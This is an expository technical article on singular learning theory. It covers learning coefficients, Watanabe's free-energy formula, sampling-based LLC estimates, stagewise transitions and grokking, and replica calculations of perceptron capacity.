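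When K is a product of powers, as it is here, λ is the smallest value of 1/k among the powers k, and m is the number of variables that share it. For a⁴b² this gives λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Other functions first need a change of coordinates that turns K into such a product. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such a change always exists if K is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. The new coordinates stretch volume, so 1/k becomes (h + 1)/k, where h is the power of that variable in the stretching factor. Finding these coordinates is hard. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that does the calculation exactly for any polynomial in two variables.

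### Watanabe's formula for the free energy

The volume law leads to the free energy in a few steps. Sorting weight settings by excess loss, as with the density of states, reduces Z to a one-dimensional integral of exp(−nε) over the volume V(ε). Excess losses much larger than 1/n contribute almost nothing, so apart from the factor for the lowest loss, Z is proportional to V(1/n), or n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). This argument uses the test loss, whereas the real Z contains the training loss, which fluctuates from dataset to dataset. Watanabe proved that the fluctuations add only a bounded term:

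F = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

Here w₀ is a weight setting with the lowest test loss, and O(1) is a random term that stays bounded in probability as n grows. In a regular model λ = N/2 and m = 1, which gives the Laplace result. For the two-weight chain with a true output of zero, the terms that depend on n add up to 2.4 at n = 10,000, compared with 9.2 for a regular model with two weights.

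The average F determines the learning curve, because adding one example increases it by the expected test loss of the Bayesian prediction. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is close to λ/n, that test loss exceeds its minimum by about λ/n, instead of N/(2n). The bounded term could in principle change by more than λ/n when an example is added, but Watanabe also derived the λ/n rate directly. The rate applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, and a single trained network can do worse.

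The theorem requires independent examples from one distribution, a bounded weight space, a prior that is well behaved near the best solutions, and an analytic model. It also requires relatively finite variance, a condition that keeps the fluctuations of the loss small wherever the excess loss is small. The network does not have to be able to represent the correct rule.

Much of deep learning practice does not meet these conditions. ReLU is not analytic because it has a kink at zero. Averaging over inputs can smooth the kinks out, but not always. In the small ReLU network that Chen and colleagues studied, the test loss is analytic at many of the important weight settings but not all. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe the extension to dependent examples, such as successive words in a text, as an open problem. The theorem also describes the Bayesian posterior and does not establish that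 SGD reaches regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

Another restriction is that n goes to infinity while the network stays the same. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, and the "bounded" term can then be larger than λ log n. Even in tiny models, n may have to be huge before the limit is a good approximation. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, solved the case K = a²b² exactly for a Gaussian prior. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the slope of F against log n tends to 0.5 but is only 0.43 at n = 10,000, and by Cai's formula it doesn't reach 0.49 until n is about 10⁴¹.

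### Networks with known values

Mathematicians have worked out λ for a limited set of models, including some mixture models, three-layer perceptrons and restricted Boltzmann machines. The most useful result for deep learning is Miki Aoyagi's 2024 formula for linear networks of any depth.

For two layers, counting conditions gives the same values. Suppose both layers are 100 by 100 matrices, W₁ and W₂, so that N = 20,000 and a regular model would have λ = 10,000. If the true map has full rank, the data fix the 10,000 entries of the product W₂W₁, and λ is 5,000. If the true map is zero, λ is 3,750. The product is zero if W₁ has rank 50 and W₂ sends the 50 dimensions that W₁ can produce to zero. Restricting W₁ to rank 50 imposes 50 × 50 = 2,500 conditions, and the requirement on W₂ imposes 100 × 50 = 5,000. Half of the total is 3,750, and any other rank for W₁ needs more conditions. With a million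 examples, the predicted excess loss for the zero map is 0.00375, compared with 0.01 from the parameter count.

The learning coefficient λ therefore depends on the function being learned as well as on the network. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) shows the same for networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. For a typical function, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the network's symmetries. It is lower for certain exceptional functions, where some change of weights that is not a symmetry has no first-order effect on the output. For example, the network with output ba²x² has λ = 1/4 if the true function is zero and λ = 1/2 if it is any other function the network can represent.

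Chen and colleagues found exact values of λ for a network that compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. The network has 18 parameters, and half of that is 9. In one solution, the six pairs of weights form a regular hexagon. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which lowers λ from 9 to 8.5. In another, five pairs form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. This frees three more parameters and lowers λ to 7. The pentagon has a higher loss than the hexagon (0.069 against 0.048), so the posterior can shift from the pentagon to the hexagon as n grows.

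A ReLU network has only one rescaling symmetry per neuron, and a neuron may have thousands of weights, so these symmetries alone reduce the penalty only slightly. The penalty is much smaller only if the true function is simple enough not to need the whole network, as with the zero map.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For almost every network in use, nobody can compute λ exactly, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC of a trained network from how much its loss rises when its weights are randomly disturbed. At inverse temperature β, the free energy near a solution w* is roughly nβL(w*) + λ log(nβ). Its derivative with respect to β is the mean energy, nL(w*) + λ/β, so the mean energy above the minimum is λ times the temperature. Similarly, each quadratic degree of freedom in a solid has a mean energy of half the temperature.

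The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network and take the final weights as w*.
2. Set β = 1/log n. Watanabe proved in 2013 that at this temperature the mean energy equals the ordinary β = 1 free energy in its leading terms.
3. Localise the distribution by subtracting (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² from the exponent, which pulls samples back towards w*.
4. Sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is Langevin dynamics with gradients from small batches, and compute λ̂ = nβ × (mean sampled loss − L(w*)).

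With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600. If the average loss of the sampled weights is 0.05 higher than the trained network's loss, the estimate is about 230.

Watanabe's results imply that the estimate is correct on average in the limit of large n, but users often don't meet the conditions they assume. The theory confines samples to a bounded neighbourhood, whereas the Gaussian pull only makes them less likely to leave it. Users also often choose a different temperature from the theoretical one. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) sets nβ = 30 after a sweep over values. The theory uses n/log n, which would be that small only for a dataset of about 150 examples. With a lower nβ, the estimate reflects how volume grows at a larger excess loss, where the exponent may differ from the one at zero.

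### Tests against known values

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and the estimates followed the theoretical values across that range. They also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. No exact value exists for ResNet-18, so these comparisons can show only which network has the lower estimate.

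The linear test had a weakness because Lau and colleagues compared all their estimates with the smallest LLC, although different solutions of the same linear network can have different LLCs. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) constructed solutions whose individual LLCs they knew and tested five sampling methods on them. Every method was right on average at some step size, but a large share of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Plain SGLD also underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, though it was accurate at more typical ones. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range. On a small language model, plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but wrong values without any warning sign, while RMSProp-SGLD's failures were visible.

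The divergence occurs because steps overshoot the minimum by increasing amounts. If the loss is w⁴, for example, a step from a large w lands further from zero on the other side, where the slope is steeper. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that simple discretised Langevin dynamics diverges whenever the slope grows faster than in proportion to distance. The slope grows this fast in linear networks with two or more layers, and the standard convergence guarantees for SGLD don't cover such losses. No theorem yet explains why local sampling works as well as it does. Scherlis and Belrose avoid long sampling runs by estimating the local volume directly.

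*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) compares estimates of λ with theory on two simpler families. For maps of rank r through a two-layer linear network with 100 inputs and outputs and r hidden neurons, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was about 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is some 13 per cent too low. For polynomials of increasing degree, the estimates also fell below the theoretical value, which is half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular, but it can't, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. A more likely reason is that high powers of a number below 1 are tiny, so their coefficients barely affect the loss and these directions appear flat when sampling at a finite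 temperature.

### Noise and scale

Small batches affect the measurement of the loss as well as the steps. Cai studied this in an estimator that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, which multiplies the variance of the energy by β². This estimator also tends to λ and does not need the baseline loss L(w*), but batch noise inflates the variance. In a test with K = w² and a true λ of 0.5, the uncorrected estimate was 6.8. Cai measured the loss repeatedly at the same weights and subtracted the variance due to the batches, which reduced the estimate to 0.58.

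Cai then followed five small networks as they learned to classify handwritten digits. After 40 passes through the data, batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the raw variance estimate. Between passes 40 and 100 the raw estimate fell from 801 to 559, but the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. The rise may not reflect a change in λ, because a network in the middle of training is not at a minimum, and a slope in the loss also adds variance. The rise disappeared when Cai removed the part of the variation that a linear fit explains. The standard estimator is less reliable on such networks. After the first pass, its samples moved downhill from the starting point, so it gave −3,161, an impossible value for a learning coefficient.

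Researchers have applied LLC estimates to language models with several billion weights, but without a way to check how far the sampled weights may move. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined this problem in the billion-weight language model Pythia-1B, on the task of closing nested brackets. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. When the Gaussian pull was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only that pull and carried no information about the loss.

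They instead varied one component of the network at a time and accepted only samples that preserved the network's predictions. For changes of about 2.5 per cent of a typical weight, the average rise in loss matched the prediction from curvature alone to within 0.04 per cent. In a quadratic landscape, each direction adds about 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature exceeds a threshold set by the temperature and the sampling radius, and much less otherwise. Raising β lowers the threshold, so more directions exceed it. The curvatures in Pythia-1B have no gap between steep and flat directions, so the count kept growing, roughly as the 0.6 power of β over the highest hundredfold range they examined. An LLC estimate for a model like this therefore counts the directions that matter at a chosen temperature and radius, and two estimates are comparable only if they share those settings.

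## Sudden changes of solution as data or training time grows

Watanabe's formula can also compare different parts of one network's weight space. Chen and colleagues divide the space into regions, each with a lowest-loss setting w* in its interior. When n is large, the free energy of a region is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c,

where L is the test loss at w*, λ is its LLC, and c is a constant that depends on the prior and the shape of the region. As in the earlier two-region example, the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability, but the volumes are no longer fixed. The part of a region that fits well enough to count shrinks as n^(−λ), so a region with a high LLC loses volume faster.

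Suppose one region has a loss lower by ΔL than another and an LLC higher by Δλ. If their constants are equal, their free energies cross where

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL.

The posterior gives more probability to the simpler region when n is below the value at which the two regions' free energies are equal, and to the region that fits better when n is above it. Chen and colleagues call this internal model selection, by analogy with choosing between whole models. If the region with the lower loss also has the lower LLC and the lower constant term, its free energy is lower at every n and no switch occurs.

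### The pentagon and the hexagon

Chen and colleagues tested this on the six-input network described earlier, the toy model of superposition that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix, and each example has a single non-zero input between 0 and 1. The columns of W are arrows in a plane, and their tips are the corners of the hexagon and pentagon solutions. The hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819, and the pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874.

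The ratio Δλ/ΔL is 1.5/0.02055, or about 73, which puts the crossing at n = 445. Chen and colleagues also include a constant from their Gaussian prior, which gives less density to the hexagon because its weights are larger. The constant adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's and moves the predicted crossing to n = 601.

They then sampled the posterior with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using ten datasets at each n, and classified the samples by number of corners. The most common shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 examples.

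This close agreement depends on how one normalises the loss. Their stated likelihood is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), where f(x) is the network's output, so the energy of one example is half the squared error. The losses in the calculation are full squared errors. Restoring the half gives much later crossings:

| Loss per example | First two terms only | With the prior constant |
|---|---|---|
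| Squared error, as published | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error, as in the stated likelihood | 1,010 | 1,317 |

If the sampler used the likelihood as written, the prediction is too high by a factor of about two. If its code left out the factor of 1/2, the prediction still agrees with the experiment. The constant is also uncertain because it covers only the prior density and omits, for example, the curvature around each solution. With the factor of 1/2 included, the omitted terms would have to favour the hexagon by about 5.8 to bring the crossing down to 650, which is possible in a model with 18 parameters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the posterior switches in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence for the predicted number of examples at which it switches.

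The sampling is reliable only over a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 examples, many samples are far from any known solution. At 4,000 examples, most chains started near a variant of the pentagon and rarely left it, although the hexagon has a lower loss.

### Transitions during training

In ordinary training n is fixed and only the number of steps grows, so the crossing formula does not apply directly. The loss can still stay level for a long time and then drop suddenly. Chen and colleagues trained the toy model with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a high-loss solution in which four arrows form a square. Fewer than a third of 30 runs made a transition. In those that did, the loss levelled off at the values of known polygons, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop in loss. They call this pattern "opposing staircases".

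The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever training moves from one region to another, the posterior also shifts between the same two regions at some number of examples. For the step from one kind of square to the pentagon, the free energy formula puts this shift near 380 examples. The analysis was inconclusive for two of the steps between different squares, because the shift would come at a small number of examples, where the formula's constants matter most.

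The hypothesis allows for shifts in the posterior that have no counterpart in training, and the main shift in this model is apparently one of them. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior samples at 1,000 examples were mostly hexagons. They suggest that a region can be too distant, or the barrier in between too high, for SGD to have an appreciable chance of reaching it.

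Some runs instead moved from the pentagon to a variant with the same five corners but a positive bias on the sixth output. This variant has a loss of 0.06180 and an LLC of 8.5. On the published normalisation, the free energies of the two pentagons cross near n = 1,600, where the hexagon is already far more probable than either. This crossing still counts as an antecedent, so the hypothesis requires little more than a rise in the LLC when the loss falls.

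### Stages in transformers and in reinforcement learning

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in the training of two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One had about 3 million weights and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training, divided each run where the LLC curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in each network that matched these stages.

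The language model first learned which word fragments tend to follow which, then common longer sequences. After that it formed an induction circuit, a set of components that lets it continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text. Most stages coincided with a change like these, and training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. In the regression network, Hessian statistics did not show clear boundaries between stages.

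In some stages, however, the LLC fell, which does not fit the staircase pattern. Hoogland and colleagues describe the link to Bayesian transitions as an analogy that guided their method. They drew the stage boundaries before examining a range of measures for changes, so some matches may be coincidences.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own. They proved a free energy formula for the distribution proportional to the prior times exp(−n × estimated regret). The proof assumes that an agent can never earn more by luck than the best average reward from its starting point. This is true if every action has a fixed result and the network can represent an optimal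 policy.

In their experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. The mouse went through three stages:

| Stage | Behaviour | Mean estimated LLC over 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
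| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret dropped sharply at each transition between stages. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced the largest share of runs with two transitions. Under some other settings, the mouse skipped the second stage. During the third stage, the LLC gradually fell in every run, although the behaviour hardly changed.

They connect the result to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues a goal its designers did not intend. A mouse whose training stopped in the second stage would run to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. According to the crossing formula, the posterior can give such a policy more probability than the optimal one when data are limited, because the simpler policy fills more volume.

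The rising LLC is only weak evidence for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because a policy that responds to the position of the cheese constrains more of the weights than one that ignores it, whatever process finds the policy. Elliott and colleagues do not settle how their distribution relates to the weights that SGD reaches.

### What a proof for deep linear networks would have to show

Deep linear networks are a natural place to look for that relation because theorists understand both their training and their learning coefficients. When training starts from small weights, the network learns the independent directions of the true map one at a time, strongest first, and the loss can level off before the network learns each new one.

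The posterior also includes strong directions first as the number of samples n grows. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the output noise has unit variance, and a direction has strength s. In a two-layer network, the weights for that direction grow roughly as exp(st) from their small starting values, so the time to learn it is proportional to 1/s. Including the direction lowers the loss by s²/2 and raises the complexity by Δλ, so the posterior favors including it once n/log n exceeds 2Δλ/s². Doubling s therefore halves the training time but divides the critical n/log n by four. Training and the posterior add directions in the same order, but they would do so even if they were unrelated.

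A proof of the hypothesis would first need a free energy for each plateau. Chen and colleagues cite results that, under some conditions, every local minimum of a linear network's loss is a global minimum. The intermediate plateaus are then at saddles, where the loss still falls in some direction. The free energy formula requires the point at the centre of a region to have the lowest loss in that region, and a saddle does not. The proof would have to define regions that avoid this problem or extend the formula to saddles. It would then have to show that the free energies cross for every transition that training makes, whatever the true map.

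Even this would establish only a correspondence. To explain training, a proof would also have to derive the probability that SGD is in each region at a given time and show that it depends on λ. Gradient descent without noise passes through the same sequence of plateaus, so the noise would have to make a measurable difference.

### Grokking: which solution has more volume

In 2022, researchers found that small transformers trained on arithmetic could fit all their training examples early, stay near chance on test examples for a long time, and then abruptly get nearly all the test examples right. This is called grokking. A common task is modular addition, in which the network receives a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime p. The training loss is already close to zero when test accuracy jumps, so a large drop in training loss cannot explain the jump.

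Free energy suggests why a network might move from one solution to another. If two regions of parameter space fit the training data equally well, the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC) has more posterior probability. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) proposes that training first reaches a memorising region with a high LLC and later moves to a generalising region with a lower one. The paper uses this difference in LLC to explain which region is preferred, and attributes the timing of the move to the dynamics of SGD.

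A two-layer network with 1,024 hidden neurons was trained on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds, and its local learning coefficient (LLC) was estimated from the training data alone. The LLC rose to a peak and then declined as test accuracy increased, while training accuracy stayed almost constant. This is the opposite of the staircase pattern, in which the LLC rises as the network improves. It also fits the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis poorly. If the generalising region has the lower LLC and fits at least as well, the free energies of the two regions, computed from the first two terms of the formula, never cross as the amount of data grows.

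Cullen and colleagues' exact formulas do not establish that the generalising solution has the lower LLC. With K hidden neurons, their value for the memorising solution is at most pK/2, and their reference value for the generalising one is K(3p − 1)/2. For this network the values are at most 27,136 and 80,896, which is the reverse of the proposed order. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights. The generalising value would be lower if many neurons duplicated each other, but the order would change only if no more than about a third of them were distinct. The evidence for the proposed order is therefore the measured LLC curve.

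Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, found a similar simplification in a 48-layer transformer, though they did not measure its LLC. Instead, they rounded the weights to four levels and estimated the length of the shortest program that could generate the resulting pattern. This estimate fell sharply as the network began to generalise, and afterwards they could bypass a block of middle layers with almost no loss of accuracy.

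### Grokking: why the change comes so late

Weight decay can explain a late improvement in test accuracy without thermodynamics. It keeps pulling the weights towards zero after the training loss has become small, so they drift slowly along the set of solutions towards smaller values. This takes longer when the decay is weaker. If solutions with smaller weights generalise better on the task, test accuracy improves during this drift.

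Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, instead compare grokking to the behaviour of glass. A liquid that cools quickly can become trapped in a disordered solid state and then slowly relax towards a more stable one. In this comparison, the fast fall in training loss corresponds to the cooling, and the later generalisation to the relaxation.

One study trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 67, using half of all pairs as training data. It used a version of Wang–Landau sampling to estimate the entropy at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. At a given low training loss, the states with the most volume generalised far better than those that ordinary training reached first. The study found no dip in entropy between the memorising and generalising states, and concluded that grokking is not a first-order phase transition,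 in which a barrier separates two distinct states, as when water freezes. This contradicts a 2023 theory by Noa Rubin and colleagues for two-layer networks.

They also built an optimiser from the sampling method. It almost eliminated the delay on modular addition without weight decay, and often found generalising solutions with large weights. Shrinking weights therefore cannot be the only route to generalisation on this task.

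The entropy measurement gives less direct evidence about the delay. Two weight settings with similar loss and accuracy can be far apart in weight space, so the entropy surface can be smooth even when barriers separate them. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) argues that the analysis does not describe the dynamics and simply attributes the delay to weights that move slowly once the gradients are weak.

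*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that the weights wander at random through the set of zero-loss settings, from narrow valleys into wide ones. The time a random walk takes grows as the square of the distance, so if memorising takes 1,000 steps, grokking should take about a million. The paper's simulation gave figures of this size, but one pair of numbers is a weak test, and the prediction assumes that the weights travel equally far in both phases.

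If the weights must instead cross a barrier, the waiting time may follow the Arrhenius law of chemistry, which makes it proportional to exp(barrier height/temperature). Lakkapragada tested a version of this law on 500 networks learning addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. The logarithm of the delay was only weakly related to the change in estimated free energy. The fitted slope was negative, which Lakkapragada counts as support, although the equation as written implies a positive slope. In a second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

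Neither test measured a barrier. Lakkapragada used the difference in free energy between the two states, but the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between them. A chemical reaction, for example, can release a lot of energy and still be very slow. Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok also removes the longest waits.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) provides a more direct test. It traps deep linear networks with weight decay in a poor solution and measures how long SGD takes to escape. The logarithm of the escape time was proportional to batch size divided by learning rate, as the law predicts if temperature is proportional to learning rate divided by batch size. The fitted barrier was 0.15, about 50 times the lowest barrier on any path (0.003). The paper attributes the difference to corrections for entropy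 and curvature in 170 dimensions. These results support noise-driven escape once a network is trapped, but they do not show that ordinary grokking starts from such a trap.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the final state of training changes abruptly as the amount of data grows. Physicists identify a phase transition by checking whether a change becomes sharper in larger systems. Bi and colleagues used the prime p as the system size and varied the fraction of all pairs in the training set, with 50 seeds for each combination. They measured how strongly each trained network's internal activity was concentrated in five directions.

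The change became sharper as the prime p increased, and curves for different primes crossed near a training fraction of 0.4. The variation between seeds at the transition also kept growing with p. A power law fit this growth much better than a curve that levels off, the only smooth alternative tested. At the two largest primes, one statistic suggested a first-order transition, but the seeds did not split into the two clear groups expected if two states coexisted.

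These results do not directly contradict the glass experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained on half the pairs, which is above the boundary that Bi and colleagues found, although the networks differed. A barrier at a first-order boundary can disappear farther from it, so testing the glass account would require measuring entropy at training fractions near 0.4.

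## How many weight settings fit random data

Measuring the entropy of a transformer's solutions takes long sampling runs, but theorists can calculate it for a single neuron that memorises random data. In Hopfield's memory model, a simple rule for setting the connections lets N neurons store about 0.14N random patterns, as Gabrié and colleagues recount. Gardner wanted to know how many patterns the best possible connections could store. Each pattern puts a separate condition on the connections into each neuron, so it is enough to study one neuron, called a perceptron.

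### The Gardner volume

A perceptron with N weights outputs +1 for an input x if w·x/√N is positive and −1 otherwise. In the standard problem, each input consists of N independent Gaussian numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the input. There are n = αN examples. Continuous weights can lie anywhere on the sphere where their squares add up to N. Fixing the length doesn't limit which outputs the perceptron can produce, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves every output unchanged. Physicists call the version with binary weights, each +1 or −1, the Ising perceptron.

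A solution must satisfy y(w·x)/√N ≥ κ for every example, where κ is the margin. At κ = 0 the weights only have to classify each example correctly, while a positive margin also requires the classifications to stay correct when the inputs change slightly.

The Gardner volume Z is the prior volume of the solutions or, for binary weights, their number. It is the partition function of the earlier sections, with the number of wrong answers as the energy and β infinite, so a weight setting that gives even one wrong answer contributes nothing to Z. The logarithm of Z is the entropy of the solutions. In the limit of large N, solutions almost certainly exist if the load α is below the storage capacity and almost certainly do not if it is above.

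### The expected number of solutions

For binary weights at zero margin, the expected number of solutions takes one line. There are 2^N weight settings, and each has a chance of 2^(−αN) of getting all αN coin flips right, so the expected number is

2^N × 2^(−αN) = 2^((1−α)N).

The probability that at least one solution exists cannot exceed this number. With 1,000 weights and 1,020 examples, that probability is below one in a million, so the capacity cannot exceed α = 1. Information theory gives the same limit, because N binary weights hold N bits and cannot reproduce more than N random labels.

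Below α = 1 the expected number of solutions is huge, but a typical dataset may still have none. With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, the expected number is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, yet nearly every such dataset has no solution. The average is this large because a few datasets have enormous numbers of solutions.

Adding the examples one at a time shows how this happens. Suppose a fraction f of the current solutions output yes for the next input. The coin flip that picks the label then leaves either f or 1 − f of them. These average to one half for any f, so the expected number of solutions halves with each example. But if f is 0.8 every time, two examples typically leave 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of the solutions, compared with 0.25 for an even split. After 100 examples, the typical fraction left is about 2^(−132), while the mean is still 2^(−100).

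The split is usually uneven because the solutions all fit the same earlier examples and so tend to agree on the new label. Minus the logarithm of the surviving fraction is also the loss of the Bayesian prediction on that label, by the identity for the growth of free energy. On random labels, this prediction has a higher loss on average than a 50/50 guess, because it favors one label on the basis of accidental agreement among the solutions.

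Physicists call the logarithm of the mean of Z the annealed average and the mean of log Z the quenched average. The quenched average describes a typical dataset and is never larger than the annealed average. For continuous weights, the annealed average does not reveal a capacity, because the mean volume is a fraction 2^(−αN) of the sphere and falls smoothly over the whole range of loads α.

The simple count works for one variant, the symmetric binary perceptron, which requires w·x/√N to lie between −κ and κ. If w is a solution, −w is too, so the solutions average to zero. Gong and Li (2026) note in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that the expected number of solutions gives this model's true capacity. At κ = 1, a random weight setting satisfies each condition with probability 0.683, so the capacity is log 2/(−log 0.683), or 1.82.

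### The replica method

The mean of log Z is hard to compute directly because the logarithm sits outside a sum over all weight settings. The replica method starts from the identity

log Z = lim (Zʳ − 1)/r as r → 0.

When r is a whole number, Zʳ has no logarithm in it and is much easier to average. Malatesta (2025), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, works through the calculation, which goes as follows:

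1. Take r copies, or replicas, of the perceptron. Each has its own weights, and all face the same examples. Zʳ counts the ways to make every copy a solution.
2. Average over the data. With Gaussian inputs, the probability that all the copies get a random example right depends only on their overlaps, q_ab = w_a·w_b/N. The overlap is 1 for identical copies and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two copies are both right with probability 1/4 + arcsin(q)/2π, which is 1/4 at q = 0, 1/3 at q = 0.5 and 1/2 at q = 1.
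3. Group the terms by overlap. Each set of overlaps contributes exp(N × (entropy per weight of such copies + α × log probability of success)). When N is large, only the set with the largest exponent matters.
4. Assume a simple pattern for these overlaps, write the result as a formula in r, and let r go to zero.

Step 4 usually starts by assuming replica symmetry, which means that every pair of copies has the same overlap q. This is a natural guess because the copies are interchangeable. The overlap then serves as the order parameter, a single number that summarises the state of the system, as magnetisation does for a magnet. In this case, q is also the typical overlap between two solutions drawn at random for the same dataset.

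For binary weights at zero margin, the resulting entropy per weight is

s = −½q̂(1 − q) + ⟨log 2cosh(√q̂ z)⟩ + α⟨log Φ(z√(q/(1 − q)))⟩.

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable, angle brackets denote an average over z, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The auxiliary variable q̂ controls how strongly individual weights are biased towards +1 or −1. Both q and q̂ take the values at which s is stationary.

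The last term is the average logarithm of the surviving fraction f. For a new input, the values of w·x/√N across the solutions form a Gaussian with centre z√q and variance 1 − q, so the fraction on the positive side is f = Φ(z√(q/(1 − q))). The entropy falls faster as the solutions grow more alike. At q = 0, f is always 1/2, and each example lowers the entropy by log 2, or about 0.69. At q = 0.5, f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each example lowers the entropy by exactly 1 on average.

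The method is not a proof, because many different functions agree at every whole number r and disagree near zero. Step 3 also takes N to infinity before r goes to zero, although the definition requires the opposite order.

### Where replica symmetry fails

With continuous weights and a margin of zero or more, each example confines the solutions to one side of a plane. The remaining region is convex, so it is in one piece, and replica symmetry gives the right answer. As the load α grows, the solutions become more alike and their overlap q rises. For zero margin, q reaches 1 at α = 2, where the region shrinks to a point and the entropy goes to minus infinity.

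The same formula cannot be right for binary weights at high loads. It gives q = 1 only at α = 4/π, or about 1.27, which is above the limit of 1 from the simple count. Its entropy also turns negative at α ≈ 0.833, but the logarithm of a count cannot be negative unless the count is zero. A common test of replica symmetry is whether the replica-symmetric solution is stable against small changes in the overlaps. The binary perceptron passes this test, so passing it does not guarantee that the formula is correct.

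Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard resolved the problem in 1989 with one-step replica symmetry breaking. In this scheme the copies fall into groups, which correspond to separate clusters of solutions, and copies overlap more within a group than between groups. They found that the clusters are too small to add to the entropy per weight, so the replica-symmetric entropy remains correct until it reaches zero. This happens at a load of about 0.833, which is the capacity. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* calls the agreement between the two calculations a coincidence that nobody could have foreseen from the symmetric one, which alone gives only an upper limit.

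As solutions run out, those with continuous weights merge into one before they vanish, but those with binary weights stay apart. At capacity, two typical binary solutions still differ in about 22 per cent of their weights, based on the distance of 0.218 in Malatesta's figures.

### The effect of a margin

A margin lowers both capacities. For continuous weights, the replica-symmetric result is

α_c(κ) = 1/⟨max(0, κ + z)²⟩,

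which equals 2 at κ = 0. For binary weights the capacity has no such closed form, and theorists find numerically where the entropy reaches zero. The expected number of solutions still gives a simple upper bound. If p is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds κ, the bound is log 2/(−log p).

| Margin κ | Capacity, continuous weights | Upper bound, binary weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 (capacity 0.833) |
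| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

At a fixed load, solutions with a larger margin are exponentially rarer, and Malatesta shows that they also lie closer together.

A negative margin tolerates some wrong answers. Each example then removes only a cap from the sphere, and the remaining region need not be convex or even connected. The formula for continuous weights becomes an upper bound, and physicists expect the exact value to need full replica symmetry breaking, in which the groups contain endlessly nested subgroups. Aronow and Lopatto address this case in a 2026 preprint cited in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models* (2026).

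### Which capacities are theorems

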